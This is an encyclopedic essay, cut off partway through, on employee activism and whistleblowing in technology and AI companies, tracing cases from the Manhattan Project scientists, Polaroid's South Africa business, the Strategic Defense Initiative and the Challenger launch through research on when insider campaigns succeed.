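# Employee activism and whistleblowing in technology and AI companies

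## What employee activism and whistleblowing are

Employee activism is organised effort by employees to change what their employer does on a social, ethical or political matter. In whistleblowing, a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Both are older than the technology industry and also happen in hospitals, factories and government departments. Technology workers have used them to oppose contracts with armies, border agencies and police forces, and more recently to warn about AI systems their employers are building.

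Employee activism and whistleblowing overlap, and people often use the words loosely. The basic difference is that an activist has to get other people to act together, while a whistleblower has to tell somebody something they did not know.

### Employee activism

Reitz, Higgins and Day-Duro write in *The do's and don'ts of employee activism* that the term has no single definition. A workable definition, from an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is coordinated action by employees on a societal problem connected to the company they work for. This excludes complaints made by one person alone and most disputes over pay. Unions sometimes take up social causes too, but they deal mainly with wages and working conditions, and US law regulates how they form and negotiate. Employee activists have no such rules to follow and no recognised role in collective bargaining.

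The same article gives the example of Amazon, where employees who owned shares in the company filed a shareholders' resolution in 2019 criticising its part in climate change. Amazon responded by pledging to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2040. Activists' tactics range from persuasion, such as making the case to a senior executive, to disruption, such as walkouts and sit-ins. Research suggests that employees mostly choose persuasion because they think it is safer and more effective.

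An insider activist pursues this kind of change while working inside the organisation, and when the activism relies on persuasion, one person may do much of the work. A manager at the financial data company Bloomberg wanted it to develop measures of companies' environmental and social performance, but colleagues doubted that these had much to do with the business. He won over a prominent manager in the traditional equities group who had no connection to the company's sustainability work, and wider support followed. An outside campaigner would probably not have known whom to ask. Stoeber writes in *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* that insiders can mobilise others more effectively than outsiders because they have internal knowledge and access to a company's internal politics.

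How common employee activism is depends heavily on what one counts. In a 2019 survey by the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, 38 percent of employees at medium-sized and large firms said they had spoken up about their employer's actions on a controversial issue. That figure includes people who spoke up in support of their employer and people who spoke up alone. For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched US newspapers back to the 1980s and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. The largest group by cause, 43 actions, concerned pay, benefits and employment status, which the narrower definition leaves out. Another 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war. Abdalla argues for more radical tactics, but the counts do not depend on that argument. A bigger problem is that reporters rarely hear of the quiet lobbying that seems to make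 up most activism, so the totals are probably far too low.

### Whistleblowing, leaks and retaliation

Most researchers on whistleblowing start from the definition in Near and Miceli's 1985 paper. *Organizational Dissidence* defines whistleblowing as the disclosure by members or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so it matters a great deal whom they tell. For AI, the definition needs to cover danger as well as wrongdoing, because a company may break no law in training a model that turns out to be hazardous.

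*Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) describes the case of Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission. In 1998 he found fraud and mismanagement there and reported it through official channels. When he lost faith in them, he sent a 34-page letter with about 600 pages of documents to the president of the Green Party in the European Parliament.

Researchers disagree about whether reporting wrongdoing inside an organisation counts as whistleblowing. Some reserve the word for disclosures outside the organisation, while others include any complaint to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli take the wider view, partly because nobody had yet studied whether internal and external reports differ in practice, and partly because the organisation learns from any report that someone knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. They also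 point out that some jobs, such as internal auditing, require people to report wrongdoing. Safety staff at an AI company are similarly paid to find problems, so telling a manager about one is ordinary work. Writing to the board over the manager's head would be whistleblowing only under the wider definition. That definition seems better, since many whistleblowers report internally first and go outside only when nothing happens.

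De Maria adds the condition that the whistleblower suffers as a result. This is hard to accept as part of a definition, because a country whose law fully protected people who report wrongdoing would then have no whistleblowers.

Some employees object to a lawful policy simply because they dislike it. Near and Miceli classify attempts to change an organisation's legitimate actions as a form of dissent other than whistleblowing. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define legitimate actions as those that members and society accept as within the organisation's authority. But what people accept changes (some firms once required employees to buy their products), and Near and Miceli concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging. An engineer who thinks all weapons work is immoral could therefore claim to be blowing the whistle by signing a petition. Most such cases can be settled by checking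 whether the employee disclosed anything. A petition against a contract that everyone has read about discloses nothing, so it is activism.

A leak is an unauthorised release of internal information, usually to a journalist, and may or may not be whistleblowing. An employee who tells a reporter the launch date of a new phone has leaked but has exposed no wrongdoing. Leaking internal documents that show a danger to the public can be whistleblowing. A coalition letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025) cites the exposure of Meta's internal chatbot guidelines as a prime example of how insiders can draw attention to wrongdoing in the AI industry. Scholars also blur the distinction. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a definition of whistleblowing as the voluntary release of non-public information in moral protest, outside normal channels, which comes close to describing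 a leak with a good motive. Abdalla puts anonymous leaks to the press and whistleblowing in one category, which accounts for 33 of the 153 actions.

Retaliation means punishing an employee for protesting or reporting, with measures that range from taking away duties to dismissal. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who reported that a supplier of aircraft parts was overcharging, and who said the department then transferred him against his will. Much retaliation is harder to see than a transfer. Managers pass someone over for promotion, or colleagues stop inviting them to meetings, and the person may never be able to prove why. An organisation can also punish the employee who reported a problem and still fix the problem, because these are separate decisions.

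Whistleblowers and activists are often the same people at different times. De Maria treats whistleblowing as individual and protest as collective, and describes people moving between them: "Monday's whistleblower may be Tuesday's petitioner". He says this description is somewhat overstated and rests more on anecdote than on research.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation in decline can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Activism and whistleblowing are both forms of voice. Someone can also combine exit and voice by resigning and publicly explaining why, as the Google scientist Jack Poulson did over the company's planned censored search engine for China.

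A resignation does the employer some harm, but on its own it does not make clear what was wrong, and the person who leaves loses access to meetings, documents and colleagues. Employees who speak up can explain exactly what is wrong, but management can ignore them. They are harder to ignore when they could leave and would be difficult to replace.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies a standard account of bargaining power to AI researchers. Each side's power depends on how much it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can bear the harm to itself. Companies have a lot to lose because their products need constant maintenance, the work cannot continue with a skeleton crew, and replacements are scarce. A company that sells to the public, like Google, is also more vulnerable to bad publicity than one with a few large clients, like Palantir. Researchers have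 little to lose by walking out because they have savings and other job offers. Belfield cites press reports from 2018 of specialists with little or no industry experience earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", and advised researchers to vote with their feet.

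In a small British survey from 2019, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers generally. Because these figures rely on people's own accounts of why they left, the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure.

There are several reasons not to lean too hard on this argument:

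- Few technology workers belong to unions, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements, which limit what they can say in public even after they leave. Belfield counts both in the employers' favour.
- Scarcity can end. Estimates of the number of AI specialists at the time ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, so nobody really knew how scarce they were, and Belfield expected the supply to grow. Whether demand would keep pace was an open question in 2020, and these figures are too old to settle it now.
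- The power is very uneven. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has it, and a contractor doing piecework online does not.
- A threat to leave is weaker if every other employer who could use the same skills does the same objectionable work.

A company can cope with losing one specialist more easily than losing a team, so the Stanford Social Innovation Review article advises activists to build coalitions of employees whom the company cannot easily do without.

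### Objections to use and warnings of hidden risk

Technology workers' protests fall into two groups that call for different evidence. One group is objections to use, which are protests about a customer or purpose where the main facts are widely known and the ethics are disputed. Google employees made such an objection in 2018 when they opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI project. The facts may first come out through a leak, but once people know that the contract exists, a shareholder, a student or an employee in an unrelated department can argue about it as well as the engineers can. The employees add leverage, which grows with the number of signatures.

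A warning of hidden risk is a claim about danger that rests on facts only insiders know. Suppose an engineer has seen test results in which her company's model helped a tester plan a cyberattack despite its safeguards, and the company plans to release the model anyway. Outsiders cannot check her claim. If only a small team saw the results, most of her colleagues cannot check it either, so she would struggle to gather many signatures for a petition. If she describes the danger in general terms, the company can deny it or say she misunderstood the test. If she publishes the results, people can judge for themselves, but disclosing confidential material is her main legal risk because it gives her employer a reason to dismiss or sue her.

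The distinction is about evidence and does not exactly match the one between activism and whistleblowing. People can campaign together over hidden risks, as they did in June 2024 with the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It came from more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Some cases are mixed. The public could already see Facebook's product, and people had argued for years about whether it was bad for politics. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former data scientist at the company, revealed that Facebook's own research showed it amplifying hate, misinformation and political unrest.

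Warnings of hidden risk matter most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff's work includes running safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. The signatories of the 2024 letter named three things that the companies know and the public does not: what the systems can and cannot do, how adequate the protective measures are, and how large the risk is for different kinds of harm. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, included the same passage in his written testimony to the US Senate that September (Saunders, 2024). The signatories added that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

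They were describing their own industry, with first-hand knowledge and a cause to promote. The general claim is still easy to believe, since whoever tests a model before release will know things about it that nobody else does, unless the company publishes the results or lets outside testers in. But an insider who raises an alarm can be wrong. A safety researcher may see one set of tests and not the safeguards that another team has added, and experts can disagree about what a worrying test result means in the real world.

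### Four tests of success

Campaigners and companies both have reasons to announce victories early, and "success" can mean at least four things:

1. The company promised something.
2. It changed a decision.
3. The change lasted, meaning that the concession was still in force years later.
4. The outcome in the world changed.

Amazon's climate pledge passed the first test on the day the company made it. Whether emissions will reach zero by 2040 is a separate question, and a company has a long time to abandon a pledge with such a distant deadline.

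The tests can give different results, as a hypothetical case shows. A company sells face-recognition software to a city's police. In January, 900 of its employees sign a letter against the contract. In March the chief executive promises not to renew it, and in December it expires. The campaign has passed the first two tests, and it will pass the third if the company is still refusing police work five years later. But the following January a rival signs a contract with the same police force, and by spring the police are using the rival's software with the same cameras, so nothing has changed for the people who walk past them.

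The last test is the hardest to apply because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. The rival might have charged more or started a year later, and either would count as a partial success. It might also have supplied less accurate software, leading the police to stop more innocent people, in which case the employees would have made the outcome worse. Other companies might have watched the protest and decided never to bid, an effect that would be very difficult to trace.

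When an insider warns of a hidden risk, it sometimes matters less that a rival could do what the company stops doing. If the warning leads the company to repair a faulty safeguard, no competitor will recreate the fault. But if it leads the company to hold back a dangerous model, a competitor may release a similar one a few months later.

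## 1945 to 1986: early objections by scientists and engineers

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb knew of a danger they could not legally describe to outsiders. Many worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret programme to make the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic matters, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven scientists at the laboratory, led by physicist James Franck, wrote a report opposing this conclusion.

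Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". Most of their argument concerned what would happen after the war. Physicists in other countries understood the basic science, so an American monopoly on atomic bombs would last only a few years. The United States would then be badly placed in an arms race, because so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities. Only an international agreement could prevent the race, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning. Franck and his colleagues therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Even if no agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should still wait, since revealing the bomb would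 start its rivals working sooner.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so Franck had to give the report to an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

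Compton also sat on a panel of four senior scientists who advised the Interim Committee, with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions.

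Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. His draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard softened it to win more. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked only that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

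Howard Gest, a chemist who signed a related text at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, later went through the archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 150 signatures across all the versions. Secrecy kept the number down. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let workers know only what their own jobs required, so many did not know they were making a bomb. Army officers stopped the petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it.

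Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it. A 1946 War Department memorandum, which Gest reproduces, gives two reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, and the scientists had been free to express their views through the panel.

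The scientists did not all agree with Szilard either. That July Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, poll 150 of them. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
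| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

Groves's deputy added the first two rows and claimed that 61 percent favoured military use. Adding the second and third rows instead gives 72 percent for a demonstration before full use. Either reading is possible because the ballot included no description of what a "military demonstration in Japan" would involve.

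The petition probably would not have changed much even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had disagreed with the Interim Committee's recommendation to give no warning. He told Truman in a meeting that the naval blockade made a full invasion unnecessary, but the plans went ahead. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest thinks that by 1945 the project had too much momentum to stop.

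Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard but failed to find it. Less well-known signers had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later government lists that sorted signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers went on working on weapons, but some signers had moral objections to that work.

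When the war ended, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer told Szilard that this was probably to stop readers concluding that there had been dissent inside the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. The Franck Report came out in 1946 with cuts. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered one line that the censors had inked out. It contained no technical information and appears to say that unannounced use might make other nations "regard us as a nascent Germany".

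### Polaroid and South Africa

In 1970 two black employees of the camera company Polaroid, the chemist Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, noticed an identity card on a bulletin board at its headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In Hunter's account, which Jones retells in *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, the card carried a co-worker's photograph, an African name and the words "Department of South Africa". They spent the next two weeks reading about the country in a library after work, according to Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid's Role In Apartheid South Africa*. They learned about the passbook, a document that black South Africans had to carry and that controlled where they could live and work. Polaroid equipment produced some of the passbook photographs.

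They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and demanded that the company stop all sales to South Africa, publicly state its position on apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. The campaign said Polaroid's system was producing passbooks for 15 million people. Company figures in The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* put its share lower, at 20 percent of passbook pictures taken in 1970, but still confirmed the main accusation that its system was used to make passbooks.

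In October 1970 more than 200 people, mostly employees, attended a protest. Polaroid made its first concession two weeks later. The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported that the company said it would halt sales of products that might serve apartheid directly or indirectly. The campaigners wanted total withdrawal, and on 27 October they called for a worldwide boycott.

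Polaroid then sent a delegation to South Africa and adopted a plan that became known as the Polaroid Experiment, which it announced in full-page newspaper advertisements. The company would sell nothing to the South African government, including the army and police, but would continue its other business in the country and would raise wages and expand training at its distributors. Hunter went to the United Nations in 1971 to argue for the boycott. The African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* records that Polaroid fired both her and Williams.

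In 1977 the Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Polaroid's distributor, Frank and Hirsch, had been selling film to the South African government in breach of Polaroid's policy. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the sales. On 21 November 1977 the company cut its business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*.

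It is hard to say how much credit the employees deserve for Polaroid's withdrawal from South Africa. A year into the boycott, the campaign claimed in Science for the People's *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* (1972) that the boycott had cost Polaroid $15 million in sales. But sales fall for many reasons, and the organisers were likely to credit the boycott. The withdrawal came seven years after the campaign began and immediately after a newspaper exposé. By then, the police killings in Soweto in 1976 and the death in custody of the activist Steve Biko had made doing business in South Africa far more embarrassing. The employees' clearest contribution was the 1970 policy, because without it the distributor's sales would not have broken a promise and Lenzner would have had a much weaker story.

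*The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the Polaroid Experiment, argues that the campaign led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student campaigns for divestment. The campaign also influenced the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code under which American firms were to treat their South African workers as they would treat Americans. South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986.

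### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. This led to a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which offered money to universities. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge not to seek or accept this money. Thousands of researchers signed, including more than half the professors in the twenty leading physics departments. The signers thought that the defence could not work as promised and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. The pledge hurt the programme's reputation more than its staffing, since many other researchers applied for the money.

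David Parnas, a software engineer who had consulted for the US Navy for years, had no objection to military research. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and published his reasons in a set of short essays called *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

He argued that an engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and safely assume that it will behave similarly at the loads in between, but a tiny change in input can send a program down a completely different path. Programmers make large programs dependable by putting them into service and fixing the failures that users run into. A missile defence would get its first real test in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could fix anything. Simulations would not solve this, because they would depend on guesses about Soviet missiles and decoys,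 which the Soviet Union could change. So even if the software happened to be right, nobody could know it. The United States would not dare give up its own missiles, and the Soviet Union, unable to count on the system failing, would build more.

The remaining panel members replied that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that engineers could test separately and that could fail without bringing down the rest. Parnas answered that the parts would still have to work together under attack. Supporters of missile defence also said it did not need to be perfect, because even a partial defence would make an attacker less sure of success. Parnas's argument is strong against Reagan's original promise but weaker against this more limited aim.

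The programme continued for eight years after he resigned. Congress repeatedly gave it less money than the White House requested, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The critics gave sceptical politicians good technical arguments, but the budget deficit and the end of the Cold War would probably have shrunk the programme even without those arguments.

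### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned his employer about the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters for NASA, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between their segments. After a cold launch in January 1985, with the joints at about 53°F (12°C), Boisjoly found soot that showed hot gas had got past the first ring. Laboratory tests suggested that this happened because cold rubber springs back slowly. At 75°F a compressed ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew. The company set up a team to work on the seals, but its members struggled to get people and materials.

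On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA and recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA officials objected strongly, pointing out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

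The engineers were right, but they had not presented their best evidence. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches below 65°F had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. Everyone in the conference could have obtained those figures, but nobody plotted them that night.

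In February Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald told the commission about the engineers' opposition, and Boisjoly handed over his memos. Thiokol assigned both men to other duties until the commission's chairman objected publicly. Boisjoly said colleagues shunned him, and he soon left the company. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and had the joint redesigned.

### Secrecy, numbers and timing

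Secrecy hindered objectors most in 1945, when it limited who could sign, whom the signers could approach and what the public could learn afterwards. Hunter and Williams could confirm most of what they needed in a library, and Parnas could publish his whole argument because it used no classified information. Boisjoly's data were internal to Thiokol and NASA, but the people he had to persuade could see them. Secrecy only kept the public and the astronauts from learning of the argument before the launch.

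Protests with more participants were not reliably more successful. The pledge had far more signers than the Polaroid movement had members, yet Polaroid made concessions within weeks. Polaroid's customers could stop buying its cameras, while the Pentagon could fund other researchers.

Timing mattered more. The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck wrote his report, and Thiokol's engineers had one evening to argue against the launch. But Boisjoly had also warned his managers six months earlier, so speaking up early is not enough if nobody with authority acts. Critics of continuing sales have an advantage over critics of a bombing or a launch, because the company keeps making the decision and they can return with new evidence.

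Expert knowledge came closest to changing a decision by itself at Thiokol. For part of one evening, the company officially opposed launching purely because its engineers did, until an important customer objected. At Polaroid, Hunter's training as a chemist was irrelevant, and publicity and the threat of a boycott had more effect.

Experts have had more influence in other cases. Belfield cites research crediting nuclear scientists and strategists with a key role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. He also lists conditions that help experts persuade governments, including access to decision-makers, early involvement and a coalition more united than their opponents'. Franck and Szilard had none of these, and the physicists with the best access had advised using the bomb.

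## 1978 to 2021: research on when campaigns by insiders succeed

Single cases such as Polaroid, where employees won a concession within weeks, and Thiokol, where engineers lost an argument in one evening, cannot show which of their many differences mattered. From the late 1970s, sociologists and management scholars looked for patterns. Some observed a few organisations closely, while others followed hundreds of large companies over many years. Most studied campaigns over benefits and working conditions.

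### Movements inside organisations

In *Social Movements in Organizations*, Zald and Berger (1978) proposed treating a company like a small state whose members sometimes rebel, and described three forms of rebellion. In a coup d'état, a small group near the top removes the chief executive. In a bureaucratic insurgency, people in the middle ranks try to change a policy without their superiors' backing, often quietly. A mass movement draws in many ordinary members, as the Polaroid campaign tried to do.

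Zald and Berger offered hypotheses but no systematic data. Their main idea was that grievances alone do not explain protest, because people also need time, information and allies to act on them. Kurzman (2011), in *Organizational Opportunity*, groups their work with Hirschman's idea of voice, since both help explain how members can successfully challenge rule by a few people at the top. He adds that conflict among leaders can give challengers an opening.

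In a 1995 essay, *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully defined tempered radicals as people who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture, such as a feminist executive in a firm run by men. Meyerson and Scully recommended small wins, meaning limited changes that are worth having in themselves and that reveal who will help and who will resist. They also warned that colleagues may think a tempered radical a hypocrite, fellow campaigners may think her a sell-out, and she may stop pushing after years of compromise. The essay cannot show how often the approach works.

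Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King found that outrage does not move employees to act as it does outside activists, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism*. One likely reason is that employees depend on the organisation they are angry with. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* makes the same point about dependence, drawing on a 2016 review by Briscoe and Gupta.

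### How partner benefits spread

The best statistical evidence comes from the campaign for domestic-partner benefits, which are health insurance and other benefits for an employee's unmarried partner. They mattered most to gay and lesbian employees, who could not legally marry anywhere in the United States before 2004. For *Working It Out* (2004), Raeburn surveyed 94 companies with and without gay employee networks, interviewed 10 executives and members of 69 networks, and did three case studies. No major corporation insured same-sex partners in 1990, but more than 200 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, insured them by early 2004. Most companies that adopted the policy did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees pressed for it.

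That timing suggests employee pressure helped, but some of those companies might have acted anyway. Chuang, Church and Hu, in *Effects of Movements and Opportunities*, compared adoption rates across the Fortune 500 and found that companies with a gay employee group adopted the benefits faster than those without one. They give the example of Ford, where employees Alice McKeage and Rob Matras risked their jobs in 1994 by coming out to the company and asking it to recognise them as it recognised other employee groups. A formal group followed a year later.

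Chuang and his co-authors found that the gap between companies with and without an employee group was smaller where a few local advocacy organisations held most of the movement's resources, and where press coverage presented the benefits as good for business. They had expected the opposite, that an employee group would achieve more with strong outside support. They explain the smaller gap by arguing that inside and outside pressure can substitute for each other, since both lower management's resistance. State law and the moral tone of national press coverage had little effect.

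A comparison like this cannot fully separate the group's influence from the character of the company. Employees may be more willing to form a group where they expect a good reception, and a company that would receive them well might have adopted the benefits without being asked. In *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists* (2014), Forrest Briscoe, M. K. Chin and Donald Hambrick proposed that employees treat the chief executive's politics as a signal of whether activism is worth the risk. They inferred those politics from donations to the two main parties and looked at when gay employee groups formed in large US companies. Groups were more likely to form under liberal chief executives, so a sympathetic chief executive could be the cause of both the group and the benefits. The finding also concerns only whether people start a campaign, not whether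 they win it.

Briscoe and Safford (2008), in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, studied how a contentious practice spreads from the first targets of activism to the mainstream. Using data on partner benefits across the Fortune 500, they found that adoption by a company known for resisting activists did more to persuade other companies than adoption by one known for giving way to them. The effect is named after President Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Because he had a long record as an anti-communist, few people could accuse him of being soft on communism.

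An executive can learn more from a resistant company's decision to adopt partner benefits than from the same decision by a company that usually agrees with activists. To use invented numbers, suppose the executive thinks it equally likely that the benefits are good or bad for business. A company that usually agrees with activists would adopt them 90 percent of the time if they were good for business and 80 percent of the time if they were bad, so its adoption should raise the executive's confidence that they are good only from 50 to about 53 percent. A resistant company would adopt them 30 percent of the time if they were good and 3 percent if they were bad, so its adoption should raise that confidence to about 91 percent. Adoption by a resistant company also gives the executive political cover, since critics can hardly say that only radicals offer the benefits.

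In a follow-up, *Movement-Led Institutional Change*, Briscoe and Safford (2018) argued that as a practice spreads among companies, executives' doubts about it change, and so do the people who can influence those executives. Activists, middle managers and corporate elites therefore have their best chances at different stages of its spread.

By 2006 more than half of the Fortune 500 offered benefits to same-sex partners, twice as many as six years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*. Meanwhile, voters and lawmakers in 45 states had opposed gay marriage. The sociologist Mary Bernstein and two collaborators later reviewed data from hundreds of corporations, law firms and nonprofits. Her initial findings, reported by UConn Today in 2014, were that workplace activism on these issues was often effective even before governments required any change.

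### Protected meetings, divided managers and ready-made policies

A company can adopt a policy and then ignore it. Katherine Kellogg studied this problem in American teaching hospitals, where junior surgeons, called residents, traditionally worked far more than 80 hours a week. In 2003 the body that accredits their training set 80 hours as the limit. Many senior surgeons thought long hours made a good surgeon, and residents who went home on time risked looking weak.

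For *Operating Room: Relational Spaces and Microinstitutional Change in Surgery* (2009), Kellogg spent months observing two hospitals that were trying to apply the rule. Both had people who wanted reform, but only one changed how residents worked. At that hospital, reformers of different ranks could regularly meet away from the surgeons who opposed the change. They could find out who agreed with them, work out how to hand patients over to the night team, and promise to back each other up. Reformers at the other hospital had no such setting. Kellogg concluded that the meetings had to be private and also include everyone whose job the reform affected, because a junior resident could not hand over work in the evening unless a more senior one agreed to it.

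The study covered only two hospitals, so something else could explain the difference, but the detailed observation makes her account more convincing than a comparison of outcomes alone would. The lesson is hard to apply at technology companies, because their employees talk to each other mostly on chat systems and mailing lists that the employer owns and can read.

*From Streets to Suites: How the Anti-Biotech Movement Affected German Pharmaceutical Firms* (2009), by Klaus Weber, L. G. Thomas and Hayagreeva Rao, examines how six German drug companies decided whether to commercialise genetic engineering in the 1980s, when campaigners in the country opposed it. The movement affected the companies differently. Protest made biotechnology look like a riskier investment, which weakened the managers who favoured it. This mattered most where senior managers were already divided, because if they agreed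 on the technology, there was nobody for the protest to strengthen. Chuang and his co-authors cite the study as evidence that activists can exploit political openings inside a firm.

The protesters were outsiders, so the study does not directly show what employees can do. But it is more relevant to the disputes over military AI than the partner-benefits research is, because it concerns a company's main business. It also suggests that employees who oppose a product should find out which executives have private doubts about it.

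Other activists have got results by doing some of management's work. In *Escaping the Ellipsis of Diversity* (2021), Lisa Buchter studies gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender activists inside large French companies. Many of these companies had committed to diversity in general but left out sexual orientation in practice. The activists prepared "implementation resources", Buchter's term for training sessions, guides and other material that a personnel department could use straight away. Managers who had made vague promises then had little reason to delay, and the activists had decided what those promises would mean.

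The tactic depends on an existing company commitment and on managers who do not mind employees filling in the details. An employee can draft a diversity guide in her spare time, but drafting an alternative to a large defence contract is much harder. Engineers could perhaps write a workable procedure for testing a model before release. Working so closely with management also risks co-optation, in which the employer absorbs a campaign and makes it harmless. A review by the research group Animal Ask gives the example of official gay employee groups that depended on company money and did only what the company found acceptable.

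### What protest does to a career

Researchers usually have trouble measuring how much protesting harms people's careers, because they do not know everyone who took part or how well those people did their jobs. American football is an exception. In 2016 the quarterback Colin Kaepernick began protesting against police brutality and racial inequality during the national anthem, and other players joined him. *The Career Consequences of Workplace Protest Participation* (Rheinhardt, Poskanzer and Briscoe, 2023) compared the 50 players who protested that season with the rest of the 1,997 players in the National Football League. It followed players' careers to the end of the 2019 season, accounting for performance, experience, position, pay and contract terms.

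In a given year, a protester's odds of leaving his team were about 59 percent higher than those of a similar player who had not protested. The difference in probability is smaller than that figure suggests. In a simpler analysis, protesters were 7.4 percentage points more likely to leave in a year, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

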